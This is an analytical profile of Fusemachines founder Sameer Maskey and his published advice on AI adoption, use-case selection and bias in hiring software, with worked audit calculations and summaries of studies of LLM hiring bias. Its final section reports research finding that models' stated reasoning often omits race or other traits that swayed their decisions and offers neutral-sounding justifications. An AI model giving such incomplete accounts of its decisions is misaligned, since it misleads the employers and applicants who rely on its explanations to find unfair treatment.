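# Sameer Maskey on responsible AI adoption and governance in companies

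## Sameer Maskey and his writing for companies

Sameer Maskey is a computer scientist from Kathmandu, Nepal, who founded and runs Fusemachines, a New York company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) products and services to businesses. He is also an adjunct associate professor at Columbia University. In articles and interviews, most of them from 2022 to 2024, he has advised companies adopting AI on which uses to choose, how to prepare staff and data, how to keep software from treating people unfairly, and which decisions to leave to people. Much of this falls under AI governance, meaning the rules, checks and responsibilities an organisation sets up for its use of AI. His most detailed advice is about hiring.

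### From speech translation to Fusemachines

According to PYMNTS's *From Kathmandu to AI Frontiers*, an interview from April 2024, Maskey did not use the internet until he was 19, about the time he left Nepal to study mathematics and physics at Bates College in Maine. He spent his summers doing research elsewhere, after writing to professors across the United States until one in Alabama accepted him. Rana reported in *Sameer Maskey* (2019), a profile for the Kathmandu Post, that by the end of his third year Maskey had built a small Nepali-to-English speech translator and a program that read Nepali text aloud. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Columbia in 2008, then worked for five years at IBM's Watson research centre on question-answering systems and speech-to-speech translation. Fusemachines' *About us* credits him with more than 20 papers and at least ten patents, granted or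 pending.

Language systems of this sort learn from large collections of past examples, so Maskey is writing within his field when he warns companies that AI reproduces whatever is in its data. Employment law and the study of what predicts good job performance are outside his field, and he reports no experiment or client case of his own in his columns.

He started Fusemachines in 2013 with a product close to his research, a chatbot that answered customers' questions. In mid-2024 he told Clint Betts, in the CEO.com interview *Dr. Sameer Maskey Transcript*, that he had written the first version himself and that New York City was among the first clients. Investors and advisers warned him against calling Fusemachines an AI company, because AI funding had disappeared after earlier periods of hype. So he presented the chatbot to the city's deputy mayors as a "natural language dialog system".

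By late 2017 the company was also selling a sales assistant that filtered leads and ranked them by likelihood of success, according to Columbia University's *NYC company, with an assist from Columbia online teaching, is training AI talent*. It had 80 engineers, more than 85 per cent of them in Nepal, where it paid about a third of New York rates. To find more engineers, it had started a fellowship in Kathmandu, which drew over 400 applicants for what became 27 places. Fusemachines still teaches people AI, hires some of them, and supplies engineers to clients.

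Fusemachines' shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 23 October 2025, after it merged with CSLM Acquisition Corp., a listed shell company set up to raise money and then find a private business to take public. Fusemachines is small for a listed company. It reported revenue of $7.7 million for 2025, down from $8.8 million the year before, with about 95 per cent coming from customers in the United States.

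On 29 June 2018 Fusemachines (2018) announced that it had bought Rake, whose software helped employers attract and keep in touch with people visiting their careers pages. Rake also had an app in which job seekers could manage their search. Recruiting Headlines' *A.I. Company Acquires Rake, Job Search App* (2018) described the two firms as relatively unknown in online recruiting and noted that they had not disclosed the terms. Fusemachines wanted Rake partly to improve its own supply of AI engineers and partly to extend the AI services it sold. In his statement, Maskey focused on the Rake team's experience in recruiting technology and online education. Rake's chief executive, Michael Iacona, who had worked on recruiting technology at Monster Worldwide, became Fusemachines' chief strategy and growth officer. The announcement does not mention software that scored or rejected applicants, which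 Maskey later wrote about.

### What he has written

Maskey's advice on governance appears mainly in three columns for Built In, a technology trade publication. Built In's author page for him, *Sameer Maskey*, lists no others. The first column, *How to Overcome AI-Led Biases in Recruiting and Hiring* (2022), was published on 28 December and covers unfairness in software for hiring and managing staff. Built In's *Build an AI-Ready Workforce* followed during the surge of interest in ChatGPT and covers choosing uses for AI and training employees. The most recent, *Here's What AI Does Best in the Hiring Process* (2023), was published on 1 December and divides the work of hiring between software and recruiters.

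Maskey's guest post for the technology news site VentureBeat, *How to effectively employ data-driven HR decisions with HR analytics* (1 July 2022), is the closest in subject to these columns. He wrote it for human resources (HR) departments that want to base decisions on employee data, and told them to keep medical histories, salaries and career records confidential. He distinguished information that employees volunteer from information that a company collects from chat groups, emails or social media without their knowledge. He also urged HR departments to set their own data standards in addition to following the law. He mentioned unfairness in AI systems in one sentence near the end.

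Maskey's article for RTInsights, *Conversational AI Will Continue on Its Growth Trajectory* (2022), is mostly about markets. It describes uses for chatbots in shops, banks, hospitals and schools, and gives ethics and bias a few lines. Maskey also lists limits of chatbots, including that they could manage only simple dialogue in a restricted context. That limit no longer holds, as the article was published on 26 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared.

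The Forbes articles are about education. Fusemachines lists Maskey as a member of the Forbes Technology Council, whose members publish on the magazine's website. The company's press page lists two Forbes titles, *We Need To Teach AI In Rural America* and *Deploying Impactful AI Education Programs In Rural And Underserved America*. AIwire's 2024 profile of Maskey, *CEO Demonstrates the Power of Education*, is also mostly about education. The business site Quartz interviewed him about the skills that employees will need, and Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted the interview in *Skills for hire*.

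Journalists have also quoted him on market trends. In VentureBeat's *4 AI trends* (2022), he credited cheaper computing and more data for large companies extending AI across their operations. Later that year, in VentureBeat's *AI will thrive in 3 areas despite economic conditions, experts say*, he named data silos, which hold one department's data where others cannot reach it, as a big obstacle. The quotes are only a few sentences long and contain little advice.

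The interviews are more useful on what he fears. Over lunch in 2019 he told Rana that the frightening prospect was people misusing advanced systems, not "machines waking up and enslaving humanity", and he called facial recognition the biggest surveillance tool. At the same lunch he described a plan for drones that would carry medicine to remote Nepali villages and use facial recognition to find the right patient. Evidently he thinks the danger depends on who uses a technique and for what. He takes the same view in the hiring columns, where he treats unfair software as a fault that a careful employer can find and correct.

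### His commercial interest

Maskey gains when companies adopt AI. Fusemachines sells AI systems, trains staff and supplies specialists, so when he advises companies to buy tools, train employees or bring in outside experts, he is recommending the kinds of things his company offers. The workforce column closes by recommending a mix of in-house talent, training and external consultants. In the VentureBeat post he told HR departments that "investing in sophisticated AI-based tools is important" if they want their analysis to scale. VentureBeat advertises its guest posts as "neutral, non-vested", a label that fits poorly with an article by the head of an AI vendor. Fusemachines has since gained a commercial interest in governance too, announcing plans in December 2025 to expand the governance features of its own platforms.

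Rake matters less here than the dates might suggest. Maskey's company had bought the recruiting business before he wrote about hiring software, but Rake's products did a different job. In 2024, PYMNTS described his company's specialised systems as serving retail, health care, banking, and media and entertainment. His interest is in businesses buying AI generally, with recruiting as one possible use.

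Readers can allow for that interest without rejecting the advice. If an employer compares how often its software rejects men and women, the result is the same whoever suggested the comparison. Some of Maskey's advice would also cost a vendor money. He wrote in the VentureBeat post that spreadsheets and manual analysis can be a good first step. In the workforce column, he suggested that a company might hire one or two senior AI people instead of a large team. He sent readers to Google and IBM for guidance on fairness, and he named no Fusemachines product in any of the three columns.

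Maskey's judgments of AI as a whole deserve more doubt. He wrote, for example, that its benefits in HR "far outweigh the challenges" but gave no figures for either. A vendor also has little reason to dwell on cases where a company should buy nothing, so it makes sense to consult people without a product to sell about those.

Maskey's published view of AI in hiring changed between 2018 and 2022. In August 2018, two months after the Rake purchase, he told the Kathmandu Post that "human bias will be minimised" and that recruiters would be able to select the "right" candidate (Sijapati, *Meet the CEO on a mission to democratize Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). By December 2022 he was warning that hiring software can absorb the prejudices of the recruiters it learns from. The later statement is much less convenient for someone whose company sells AI, which is some reason to give it weight.

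### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs and wants software to sort them. The software scores each application and puts the highest scores at the top, much as the sales assistant that Fusemachines built in its early years did with sales leads.

To produce the scores, the software needs training data, the past examples from which an AI system learns patterns. Here these might be ten years of old applications, each with a record of whether a recruiter invited the person to an interview. The software finds features that were associated with an invitation, such as certain job titles or degrees, and gives higher scores to new applications that have them. It therefore learns which applicants recruiters used to choose, but the invitation records don't show whether those people did the job well. In an article for MIT Sloan, the management scholar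 Emilio Castilla urges companies to ask, before they automate any of this, who defines merit and whose career paths the process rewards.

Bias is a system's consistent tendency to treat some groups worse without good reason. If recruiters in those ten years passed over women whose records matched those of the men they invited, the software will tend to score women lower. But an employer hiring nurses has good reason to reject applicants without a nursing licence, even if more people in one group than in another lack one.

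Deleting the column for sex or race does not solve the problem, because a system can infer a trait it was not given from other information, called a proxy. Maskey's example is a person's name, which can reveal race to software that has no record of it. If applicants with certain surnames rarely received invitations in the past, those surnames can lower a score just as a missing qualification does, even if the software has no concept of race. An address or the name of a school can also be a proxy.

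Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a particular result. If a rejected job applicant asks for the reason, a recruiter can read the answer from the points when the software adds them up for five listed qualifications. When the software combines thousands of features of the application's text in ways that nobody wrote down, the recruiter may have only the score. Maskey wrote that companies should look for the reasons behind a decision "if possible", and with some systems it may not be.

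Human oversight means that people review an AI system's work and have the power and information to change the outcome. If a system ranks 2,000 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the recruiter isn't overseeing the other 1,950 decisions. Oversight is also missing if the recruiter sees every score but has no time to open the applications, or if the recruiter's manager expects the ranking to stand.

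The software described so far only produces scores. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content, so it could write the job advertisement, summarise each application or draft rejection letters. Employers can also ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. They then depend on training data that another company gathered and that they usually cannot inspect, which makes advice about checking the data harder to follow.

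An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. An agent told to fill the 20 jobs might read the applications as they arrive, rank them, write to the best candidates and book their interviews, with no recruiter approving each step. Maskey explained the idea to Betts in 2024 using the example of planning a holiday. He said ChatGPT could plan four days in Europe but could not yet book the hotels and flights, and he expected that to become much smoother within ten years. Agents that can make such bookings arrived far sooner. Only one of his three columns, the one on the workforce, mentions generative AI, and none discusses agents, so when he tells employers how to supervise hiring software, he has in mind a system that ranks applications and then waits for a person to act.

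## Weighing benefits against risks and choosing where to use AI

Maskey has worried about people misusing AI since at least 2018, but he has said less about how a company should weigh its own risks against the benefits. His workforce column gives a method for choosing where to use AI, which covers the benefits but leaves readers to assess most of the risks.

### Misuse, surveillance and lost jobs

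In *AI Entrepreneur* (9 August 2018), an interview with the Nepali magazine B360, Maskey said that doomsday was very far off, because machines would first have to be conscious and fighting for their lives, and nobody yet knew what consciousness was. He considered misuse a nearer danger. Somebody could already order a drone to kill everyone of a particular colour, he said, and the drone would not hesitate.

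The point about consciousness is the weak part of Maskey's argument. A machine can do harm that nobody ordered without being conscious. It needs only a goal, the ability to act, and a way to reach the goal that its owner did not foresee. The drone in Maskey's example is not conscious, and he places the danger in whoever gives the order. That explains deliberate harm but not accidents, where everyone means well, and a company adopting AI is much more likely to have an accident than to build a weapon.

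He told B360 bluntly that call-centre workers would lose their jobs, because a machine can talk to 2,000 people at once and doesn't get tired. He also complained of "way too much hype" and recalled a speaker on a New York panel who admitted to saying "I do AI" to make more money. Yet he listed some uses without any warning, such as predicting how large a loan someone should get, or setting a driver's insurance at $50 or $100 a month using data from the car. Those are decisions about individuals, as hiring is, and in the same month he told Sijapati that AI would reduce human bias in hiring. He seems not to have counted unfair treatment by software among the dangers yet.

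In 2019 Rana called Maskey "eminently practical", contrasting him with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had both given gloomy warnings about AI. Maskey had already dismissed Musk's predictions when he spoke to B360, and he told Rana that he did not have "that same fear". He expected AI to change life slowly and steadily. As reassurance, he said that no machine could read a philosophy book and discuss it, although chatbots were able to do so within about four years.

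### From co-pilots to agents

After ChatGPT appeared, Maskey talked more about productivity. Fusemachines' *Insights and Takeaways from AI Leadership Event* summarises a New York panel on generative AI at which he spoke, apparently in 2023. It describes generative AI as a "co-pilot" that would help people work faster and more accurately, though this is the company's wording and may not be his. Someone asked the panel which jobs generative AI would replace, but the summary names none. This account is much gentler than his answer about call centres. He was franker in the workforce column, where he wrote that AI had "reduced certain types of roles entirely".

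In its tips for preparing executives, the panel summary also advises companies to address bias and ethical concerns. In June of that year, Maskey gave a keynote in Kathmandu and, by Fusemachines' account, called for a data governance framework and AI regulations in Nepal. The account doesn't specify what the regulations should require.

Maskey has had chances to say more about the largest risks. In 2024, Betts asked him a long question about how it felt to see AI discussed everywhere, and mentioned the public argument over whether AI is "going to kill us all". According to the *Dr. Sameer Maskey Transcript*, Maskey talked about the progress of machine translation and the changing mood of investors, but did not address that argument.

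His recent letters to shareholders treat risk mainly as a matter for the company. Maskey (2025), in *Letter from the CEO's Desk*, promised an advisory board to keep Fusemachines true to its values, and tools for managing security, bias and risk. Four months later, in Fusemachines' *Letter from the CEO's Desk* (2026), he said that AI was moving from assistance to "true automation" of complex work, and predicted that specialised agents would support every department of his company. He warned about mistakes as an obstacle to sales, but did not say who would check the agents' work or which actions they would need permission for.

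His most specific list of risks since then is in *Why Nepal must build a sovereign ‘AI Factory’* (Maskey, 2026), which argued that Nepal's reliance on foreign models and cloud providers creates problems of data access, security, privacy, reliability and national control. He wanted the state to pay for a first large computing centre and to set "national guardrails". Most of these risks apply equally to a company that runs its customer service on another firm's model, because the company has to deal with the consequences if the supplier changes the model, raises the price or suffers a breach. Maskey does not make this comparison, and including it would improve his advice to companies.

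### Do the benefits "far outweigh the challenges"?

In December 2022, Maskey wrote that the benefits of "these systems" far outweigh the challenges, which is the closest he has come to an overall verdict. He was writing about AI in human resources and had just described how screening tools and performance software can pick up managers' biases. He did not mention ChatGPT, which had been released four weeks earlier, so the sentence does not show what he thinks of generative AI.

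Maskey also offers little evidence for it. The column opens with the consultancy Mercer's figure that 88 per cent of companies worldwide use some form of AI in HR. But companies may adopt a tool because it works, because they hope it will, or because their competitors have it, and the figure doesn't separate these. His later column on hiring cites a figure for what good onboarding achieves, but a company can onboard people well without AI. In the workforce column he reports that LinkedIn job posts mentioning generative AI had risen 36-fold in a year, which measures hiring demand rather than the benefits of using AI.

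To test the claim, someone would have to compare similar employers with and without the software on hours saved, the quality of the people hired and the number of good applicants wrongly rejected. Even then, the gains and losses would be hard to weigh because they fall on different people. The employer saves time, while a wrongly rejected applicant misses out on a job and usually never finds out why, so the loss does not appear in the HR department's records. An employer who looks only at those records will tend to conclude that the benefits outweigh the losses.

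Maskey has described many failures of generative AI in companies. He told PYMNTS in 2024 that many clients had deployed AI platforms and seen no return because the systems were not accurate enough for their users, and that another 10 to 20 per cent of accuracy could make a big difference. In a sponsored online interview on 17 December 2025, he said that companies try out AI in a pilot and never extend it to the whole business, and he cited a report from MIT. The transcript is in Fusemachines' *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator.

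This was probably a 2025 analysis by the MIT Media Lab. According to GetWidget's *AI Use-Case Prioritization Framework*, the analysis found that roughly 95 per cent of companies' generative AI initiatives delivered no measurable return. The figure is second-hand, and GetWidget is a vendor with something to sell. It also does not show that 95 per cent of projects were useless, because a project can have no measurable return if it lost money, if it is too new, or if nobody recorded the time it saved. Maskey said in the same interview that the return on AI can be hard to compute, since it is not always clear whether to count efficiency gains or cost savings. Still, the figure makes it hard to assume that a typical company will profit from generative AI just by buying it.

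Sources also disagree about the cause. Maskey blames low accuracy. GetWidget reports that the MIT analysis mainly blamed the choice of use and how deeply companies integrated the tool into their work, and put less blame on the quality of the model. The Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees, similarly warns in a scorecard for planning AI projects that many fail because people apply the technology to the wrong problem. Even Fusemachines' *How to Identify High-Value AI Use Cases in Your Business*, a company blog post, says that the difficulty is often in selecting the right opportunities.

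The two explanations overlap, because Maskey would raise accuracy by tuning a system to one specific problem in one industry, and somebody has to pick that problem. But a better system, which Fusemachines sells, is the remedy for inaccuracy, and it may not help a company that chose the wrong problem.

Maskey illustrates accuracy with an AI agent that handles refunds. In December 2025 he called an error rate of ten per cent a "no go" for a business with millions of customers, and by April 2026 he was writing that even one per cent might stop a full launch. On a million refund requests, those rates mean 100,000 and 10,000 mistakes. Companies care about these mistakes because customers who don't get their money complain. A rejected job applicant has no missing payment to point to and may not suspect a mistake. The commercial pressure Maskey describes should therefore do much more to make refunds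 accurate than to make hiring rejections accurate.

### From a business problem to a use

In the workforce column, published by Built In, Maskey advises companies to start with their most pressing problem, such as losing customers, predicting demand or taking too long to bring products to market. What AI can do about it depends on the company's size and stage, its data and its industry's regulations. He then advises companies to compare possible uses, pick those with the best return, and work out which people they need.

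Starting from the problem is good advice, and Maskey had to learn it. In the December 2025 interview, he said he had founded Fusemachines "the reverse way", by building the best dialogue system he could and then looking for somewhere to apply it. He happened to find a real need in customer service, where callers were waiting half an hour. The Canadian scorecard is stricter about this step than he is. A team using it must take a single problem, get from a vague symptom to a diagnosis backed by data, and make sure AI is the right tool before building the business case.

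Maskey doesn't explain in the column how to estimate a return. The summary of the New York panel gives a rough method called AIDR. A company asks whether suitable algorithms already exist, whether the project would have a tangible impact on areas such as revenue, costs or customer experience, whether it has enough data of the right type, and how often the problem recurs. The GSA, which provides buildings, purchasing and technology services to the rest of the US government, ranks projects first by impact, starting with the size of the problem. It says the decision to build or buy should depend on what the market offers and what the team can do.

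None of the four AIDR questions is about harm, and Maskey doesn't include the option of using no AI. In one of his examples, a telecommunications company chooses between an assistant that answers customers' queries and a sales assistant that predicts which leads are promising. Fusemachines was selling both kinds of product in 2018. The choices don't include fixing whatever customers keep calling about, which might be better for the company.

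### The hospital example

Maskey's other example is a hospital. It may need a diagnostic chatbot to manage patient flow, or it may gain more from using computer vision (software that interprets images) to keep staff informed of patients' vital signs. He says only that the hospital should find out which need is more pressing.

A chatbot that asks about symptoms might help if people wait for hours because nobody has separated the urgent cases from the minor ones, while cameras that track breathing or pulse might help if patients on the wards get worse between nurses' rounds. So the hospital should look at its waiting times and at its records of patients whose decline went unnoticed. AIDR would then favour the cameras on recurrence, because a ward needs to track vital signs day and night.

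But a tool that runs more often has more chances to be wrong. Suppose the cameras check each of 30 patients once a minute, which makes 43,200 checks a day. If one check in a thousand sets off a false alarm, the nurses get about 43 false alarms a day and may begin to ignore them. Suppose the chatbot handles 200 patients a day and misdirects one in a hundred. It makes two mistakes a day, and one of them might be sending a man with a heart attack to the waiting room. The chatbot has ten times the error rate but makes far fewer errors, and neither figure shows which tool is safer. These numbers are invented, but a real hospital would face the same difficulty. It would need to know what each kind of mistake does to a patient and whether anyone would notice in time.

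The risk of a chatbot's diagnosis depends largely on whether a doctor reviews it before the patient acts on it, and Maskey does not say whether one would. He was clearer about the doctor's role when he talked to Rana about medicine in remote villages. He said software would look at the symptoms and give the doctor a ranked list of five possible diseases. A doctor can reject a wrong suggestion that might lead a patient alone with a chatbot to go without care. ICT Frame's *CEO of Fusemachines Highlights AI Future at Harvard Health Hackathon in Kathmandu* (2026) covers his June 2026 keynote on AI and health, but reports only what he said about better care, diagnosis and access.

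Besides accuracy, the hospital would have to consider privacy, outages and alternatives. Cameras over beds record people undressed, asleep or with their families, and a chatbot collects symptoms that patients might not tell a relative. If an outside supplier runs the system, the hospital must decide where that data goes and what the staff will do when the service is down. It should also compare both tools with an extra nurse at the entrance and with ordinary bedside monitors. If the chatbot both books appointments and suggests diagnoses, the Canadian rule of one scorecard for each distinct task is useful, because it keeps a harmless function from making a dangerous one look acceptable.

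### Finding and training the people

After choosing a use, the company compares the skills it has with the skills it needs. Maskey sensibly points out that most employees do not have to become engineers. A company needs some people who can build AI systems and others who can use existing products "without much hand-holding". A financial analyst, for example, can learn enough modelling to build or adjust a forecasting tool. Maskey does not say who would check the analyst's model, and someone with only basic training may not notice when it goes wrong. He also suggests that a company short of AI staff could use GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes program code, but somebody still has to judge the code, and he does not say who.

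Maskey would fit the training to the role. Engineers would learn the foundations of AI, and managers would learn the features that help with their daily work. Executives, who will make decisions based on a system's output, would learn how it compares with other systems, how to measure its success and what it takes to introduce it. This is better than one course for everybody, but it leaves out how systems can fail, which all three groups need to learn. An executive who relies on a sales forecast should know when to distrust it. A manager should know whom to tell about a strange result and who has the authority to switch the system off.

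To keep trainees interested, Maskey suggests using AI to prepare lessons and track progress, and showing how it can detect a student's engagement in class. He doesn't ask whether employees would want software measuring their attention, which is odd because he had told Rana that AI could be the best tool for surveillance. An employer could leave out the engagement detection without losing anything essential.

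The last step is to let people apply what they have learned, through internal competitions, hackathons and sessions for sharing knowledge. Maskey regards applied work as the only real measure of whether training has succeeded, and he cites no other evidence that training works. In the interview that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, he said that 17 teams at his own company, Fusemachines, had experimented with generative AI and built tools for the company's own functions. He did not say how many of the tools remained in use, which would be useful to know because he has seen many pilots fail.

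Experiments like these need rules before they start. Employees should know which customer records they may paste into an outside chatbot, and a prototype should have to pass a review before it touches a real customer. The readiness framework Fusemachines offers clients includes explainability, reliable and unbiased results, monitoring and privacy controls, but Maskey put none of these into the workforce column. A company that follows the column step by step would have to add them itself, preferably while it is still comparing uses and can easily reject one.

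## Checking data and hiring decisions for bias

Maskey had outlined several of these missing checks in his December 2022 column on hiring bias. He describes how software comes to treat applicants and employees unfairly, and recommends training staff to recognise bias, improving the data, and defining a standard of fairness. His most useful advice in the column is that employers examine the people the software rejected.

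### How past preferences return as scores

Maskey explains that screening tools learn from how people would have sorted the same applications by hand, so the tools' scores reproduce old preferences. Those preferences can then reinforce themselves. If a firm's recruiters used to favour graduates of two universities, the software ranks those graduates higher, and when a recruiter invites the top-ranked applicants, her invitations become training data for the next version.

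Citing research from Harvard Business School, Maskey also warns that automated systems reject qualified people who miss one very specific requirement, before any recruiter sees them. Such a rule can be simply wasteful, but it can also produce bias. In *AI is reinventing hiring*, Castilla mentions tools that penalise gaps in employment, which disadvantages parents, especially mothers.

Software that scores employees has a similar problem, because it often learns from managers' ratings. Suppose a manager, year after year, gives full-time employees a 4 and part-time employees a 3 for resolving the same number of customer complaints. Software trained to predict those ratings will learn to mark part-time staff down, and it may then do so in departments whose managers never shared the prejudice. Maskey adds that managers can escape accountability by blaming the AI system when confronted about the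 bias. An employee who sees only the score cannot show that it came from the managers' own ratings. Castilla similarly argues that people can question a manager's judgment, while a ranking from an algorithm has an "aura of neutrality".

Maskey is also wary of software that gauges employees' mood, because its results are unreliable if some employees supply no data. For example, the people who skip a staff survey may well be the unhappiest.

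### Training staff to spot bias

Maskey would train everyone who designs, develops or uses these systems, including HR staff and IT specialists. He thinks it helps a good deal just to know that the systems are prone to bias and shouldn't make the final decision. That is sensible, but a recruiter who knows this can still miss the bias, because it may be too small to notice in individual cases.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for racial bias in hiring. They used pairs of invented candidates who differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview for a real entry-level job. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for the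 White names. It treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. A recruiter who read 100 of these pairs would find about six with different answers, four favouring the White name and two the Black name, and would reasonably put the difference down to chance.

The later models are a problem for Maskey's account of where bias comes from. Of the 13 released in 2024 or afterwards, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. If software only repeated past recruiters' preferences, the gaps should run the other way. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused the reversal by trying to correct the models after their initial training, though the experiment did not test this. Maskey's explanation fits a tool trained on one employer's records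 better than a general-purpose chatbot.

Current models can still disadvantage groups that recruiters used to pass over. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. Job advertisements that stressed qualities such as drive and independence lowered women's scores, and wording that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered non-White candidates' scores by more. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, so the effect may be weaker for applications without one.

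Staff who expect only traditional prejudices could therefore miss a real gap. Teaching them to count results by group and look for differences in both directions would be more useful.

### What better data can fix

Maskey's second remedy is to check whether data sources are reliable, adequate and diverse. He warns that the system will be biased if people of one background dominate a source. He recommends combining a company's own data with third-party data.

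In a VentureBeat article on HR analytics, Maskey distinguishes structured data, such as age, skills and race, from unstructured data, such as written performance evaluations. He attributes bias to both "undertrained AI models and humans". His VentureBeat article on retail explains why variety in data matters, though it doesn't discuss bias. A system that recognises faces needs labelled pictures of people in different lighting, with hats and sunglasses, and at different ages. A company with too few pictures can train the system first on a larger, similar collection and then on its own, a technique called transfer learning.

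More varied training data helps when a system makes mistakes because it was trained on too few examples of something, but it helps much less when the examples record unfair decisions. If recruiters invited women to interviews less often than equally qualified men, adding 5,000 more of their decisions about women would give the software more examples of the same pattern. Data from other employers helps only if those employers judged applicants more fairly, which a buyer can rarely check. Transfer learning has the same weakness, since the system may keep unwanted patterns from the larger dataset it was first trained on.

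More data can also leave proxies for ethnicity and gender in place, even after an employer has removed every name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each. The variants kept the same qualifications but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models could easily identify the groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 at recognising ethnicity from the full résumés and 0.13 after the researchers removed these details. Languages accounted for nearly all of that difference, while activities and hobbies revealed gender.

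Tan and colleagues then had 18 models score every résumé from 1 to 100, as an employer might when drawing up a shortlist. All 41 versions for a job should have tied for the top score. Instead, when the models gave only a score, the average group had a top-scoring résumé for about 30 per cent of the jobs, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged about six percentage points. Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 2.25 among the eight groups, and Malay women did worst, with 6.64.

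These figures do not measure how often real employers discriminate, because the researchers invented the résumés and deliberately used stereotypes. Some hobbies might also be relevant to the job, such as a robotics club for an engineering role. But in a separate test of four models where only the stated language differed, all four chose the Chinese version most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

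Language models learn from enormous and varied collections of text and still show bias, so variety alone evidently does not prevent it. An employer can do more by hiding details that are irrelevant to the job, such as hobbies, and checking whether the scores change. It can't hide everything. For example, a clinic that needs a Tamil speaker has to know who speaks Tamil.

### Checking the rejected applicants

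Maskey tells employers to validate the system's choices, "most importantly the ones who were rejected". He is right to emphasize rejected candidates, because an HR department's records don't show which of them were rejected by mistake.

In the table's invented example, an employer's software screens 1,000 applicants from two groups, and experienced recruiters then read a random sample of the rejected applications from each group.

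| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Passed by the software | 180 | 72 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |
| Rejected by the software | 420 | 328 |
| Qualified share of the rejected, from the samples | 10% | 25% |
| Estimated number of qualified people rejected | 42 | 82 |
| Share of all qualified applicants missed | 19% | 53% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass. Dividing group B's 18 per cent by group A's 30 per cent gives an impact ratio of 0.60. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies the four-fifths rule from US guidance, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of adverse impact if the difference is also too large to put down to chance. The test for chance compares the gap in selection rates with the variation expected if both groups had the same underlying rate. Here the gap is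 about 4.3 times the standard error, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The calculation is useful whatever happens to the legal theory behind it, which a 2025 executive order put under scrutiny.

The rejected applications help explain why B does worse, which the ratio does not show. If everyone who passed was qualified, A had 222 qualified applicants (180 plus 42), or 37 per cent of the group, and B had 154 (72 plus 82), or 38.5 per cent. The groups were therefore about equally qualified, yet the software rejected 19 per cent of A's qualified applicants (42 of 222) and 53 per cent of B's (82 of 154).

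Suppose instead that only 3 per cent of B's rejected applicants, about ten people, were qualified. The impact ratio would still be 0.60, but the software would have missed only 12 per cent of B's qualified applicants, a smaller share than it missed from A. The employer would then have to ask why so few qualified people from B applied, and whether its definition of "qualified" was fair.

That definition is the weak point of the method, because if the recruiters who read the samples share the prejudices in the training data, they will approve the software's mistakes. They should judge applications against written requirements, without seeing the software's decision or, as far as possible, the applicant's group. The employer should also check some of the people who passed, because the calculation counts all of them as qualified. The samples also need to be reasonably large. With 100 rejected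 applications from each group, the margin of error is about six percentage points for the 10 per cent figure and about eight for the 25 per cent figure.

Employers should also do the calculation separately for each job. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about four million applications from 2018 to 2022 that the company pymetrics screened using online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, an apparently acceptable ratio of 0.90. But 10.6 per cent of the individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers think the true extent is greater, because most applicants did not state their race.

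The pymetrics software did not use résumés, and the company tried to remove bias from each model. But it trained the model for each job on games played by at least 50 of the employer's current staff, so past hiring may still have influenced the results. The study cannot show whether past hiring caused the gaps.

### Asking the system for its reasons

Maskey also wants employers to look for the reasons behind a decision. He says that if they find the system relied on something like race inferred from a name, they should scrutinise and tune it. But he does not explain how to find those reasons. With a language model, the obvious way is to ask the model, since it can write a fluent explanation of any decision.

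*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's explanation of its answer can be wrong. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, while an unsound one cites something that did not. An employer looking for bias should worry most about omissions, since a model influenced by an applicant's name may mention only experience in its explanation.

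*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés with altered names, along with instructions not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When the tests included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Membership of a college's alumni network was enough to cause bias even without a name. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications throughout.

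Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models do not mention. They changed one trait at a time in 1,336 hiring cases and checked the reasoning wherever the decision changed. In four of seven models, a name associated with Black Americans raised the interview rate by 3 to 3.5 percentage points, but the models cited race as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the changed decisions. In many other tests the models did cite the trait that influenced them. Employers can therefore find some bias by reading a model's reasoning, but they can't assume race played no part because the explanation doesn't mention it.

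Unsound reasons are common too, at least in small models. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to choose between possible answers to encyclopedia questions and say what a rejected option's profile lacked. In about 32 per cent of the specific reasons, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The equivalent in hiring would be software that rejects a nurse for having no licence when the application lists one. When Rastogi added facts that really were missing, one group of three models changed its choices more often than after an irrelevant addition, but the experiment found no clear effect in another three. The models were not judging job applicants, so the percentages may not carry over to hiring.

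Asking a model for reasons doesn't reliably make its decisions fairer either. When Tan and colleagues required a short explanation before each score, the average gap between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points. Some models improved and others got worse.

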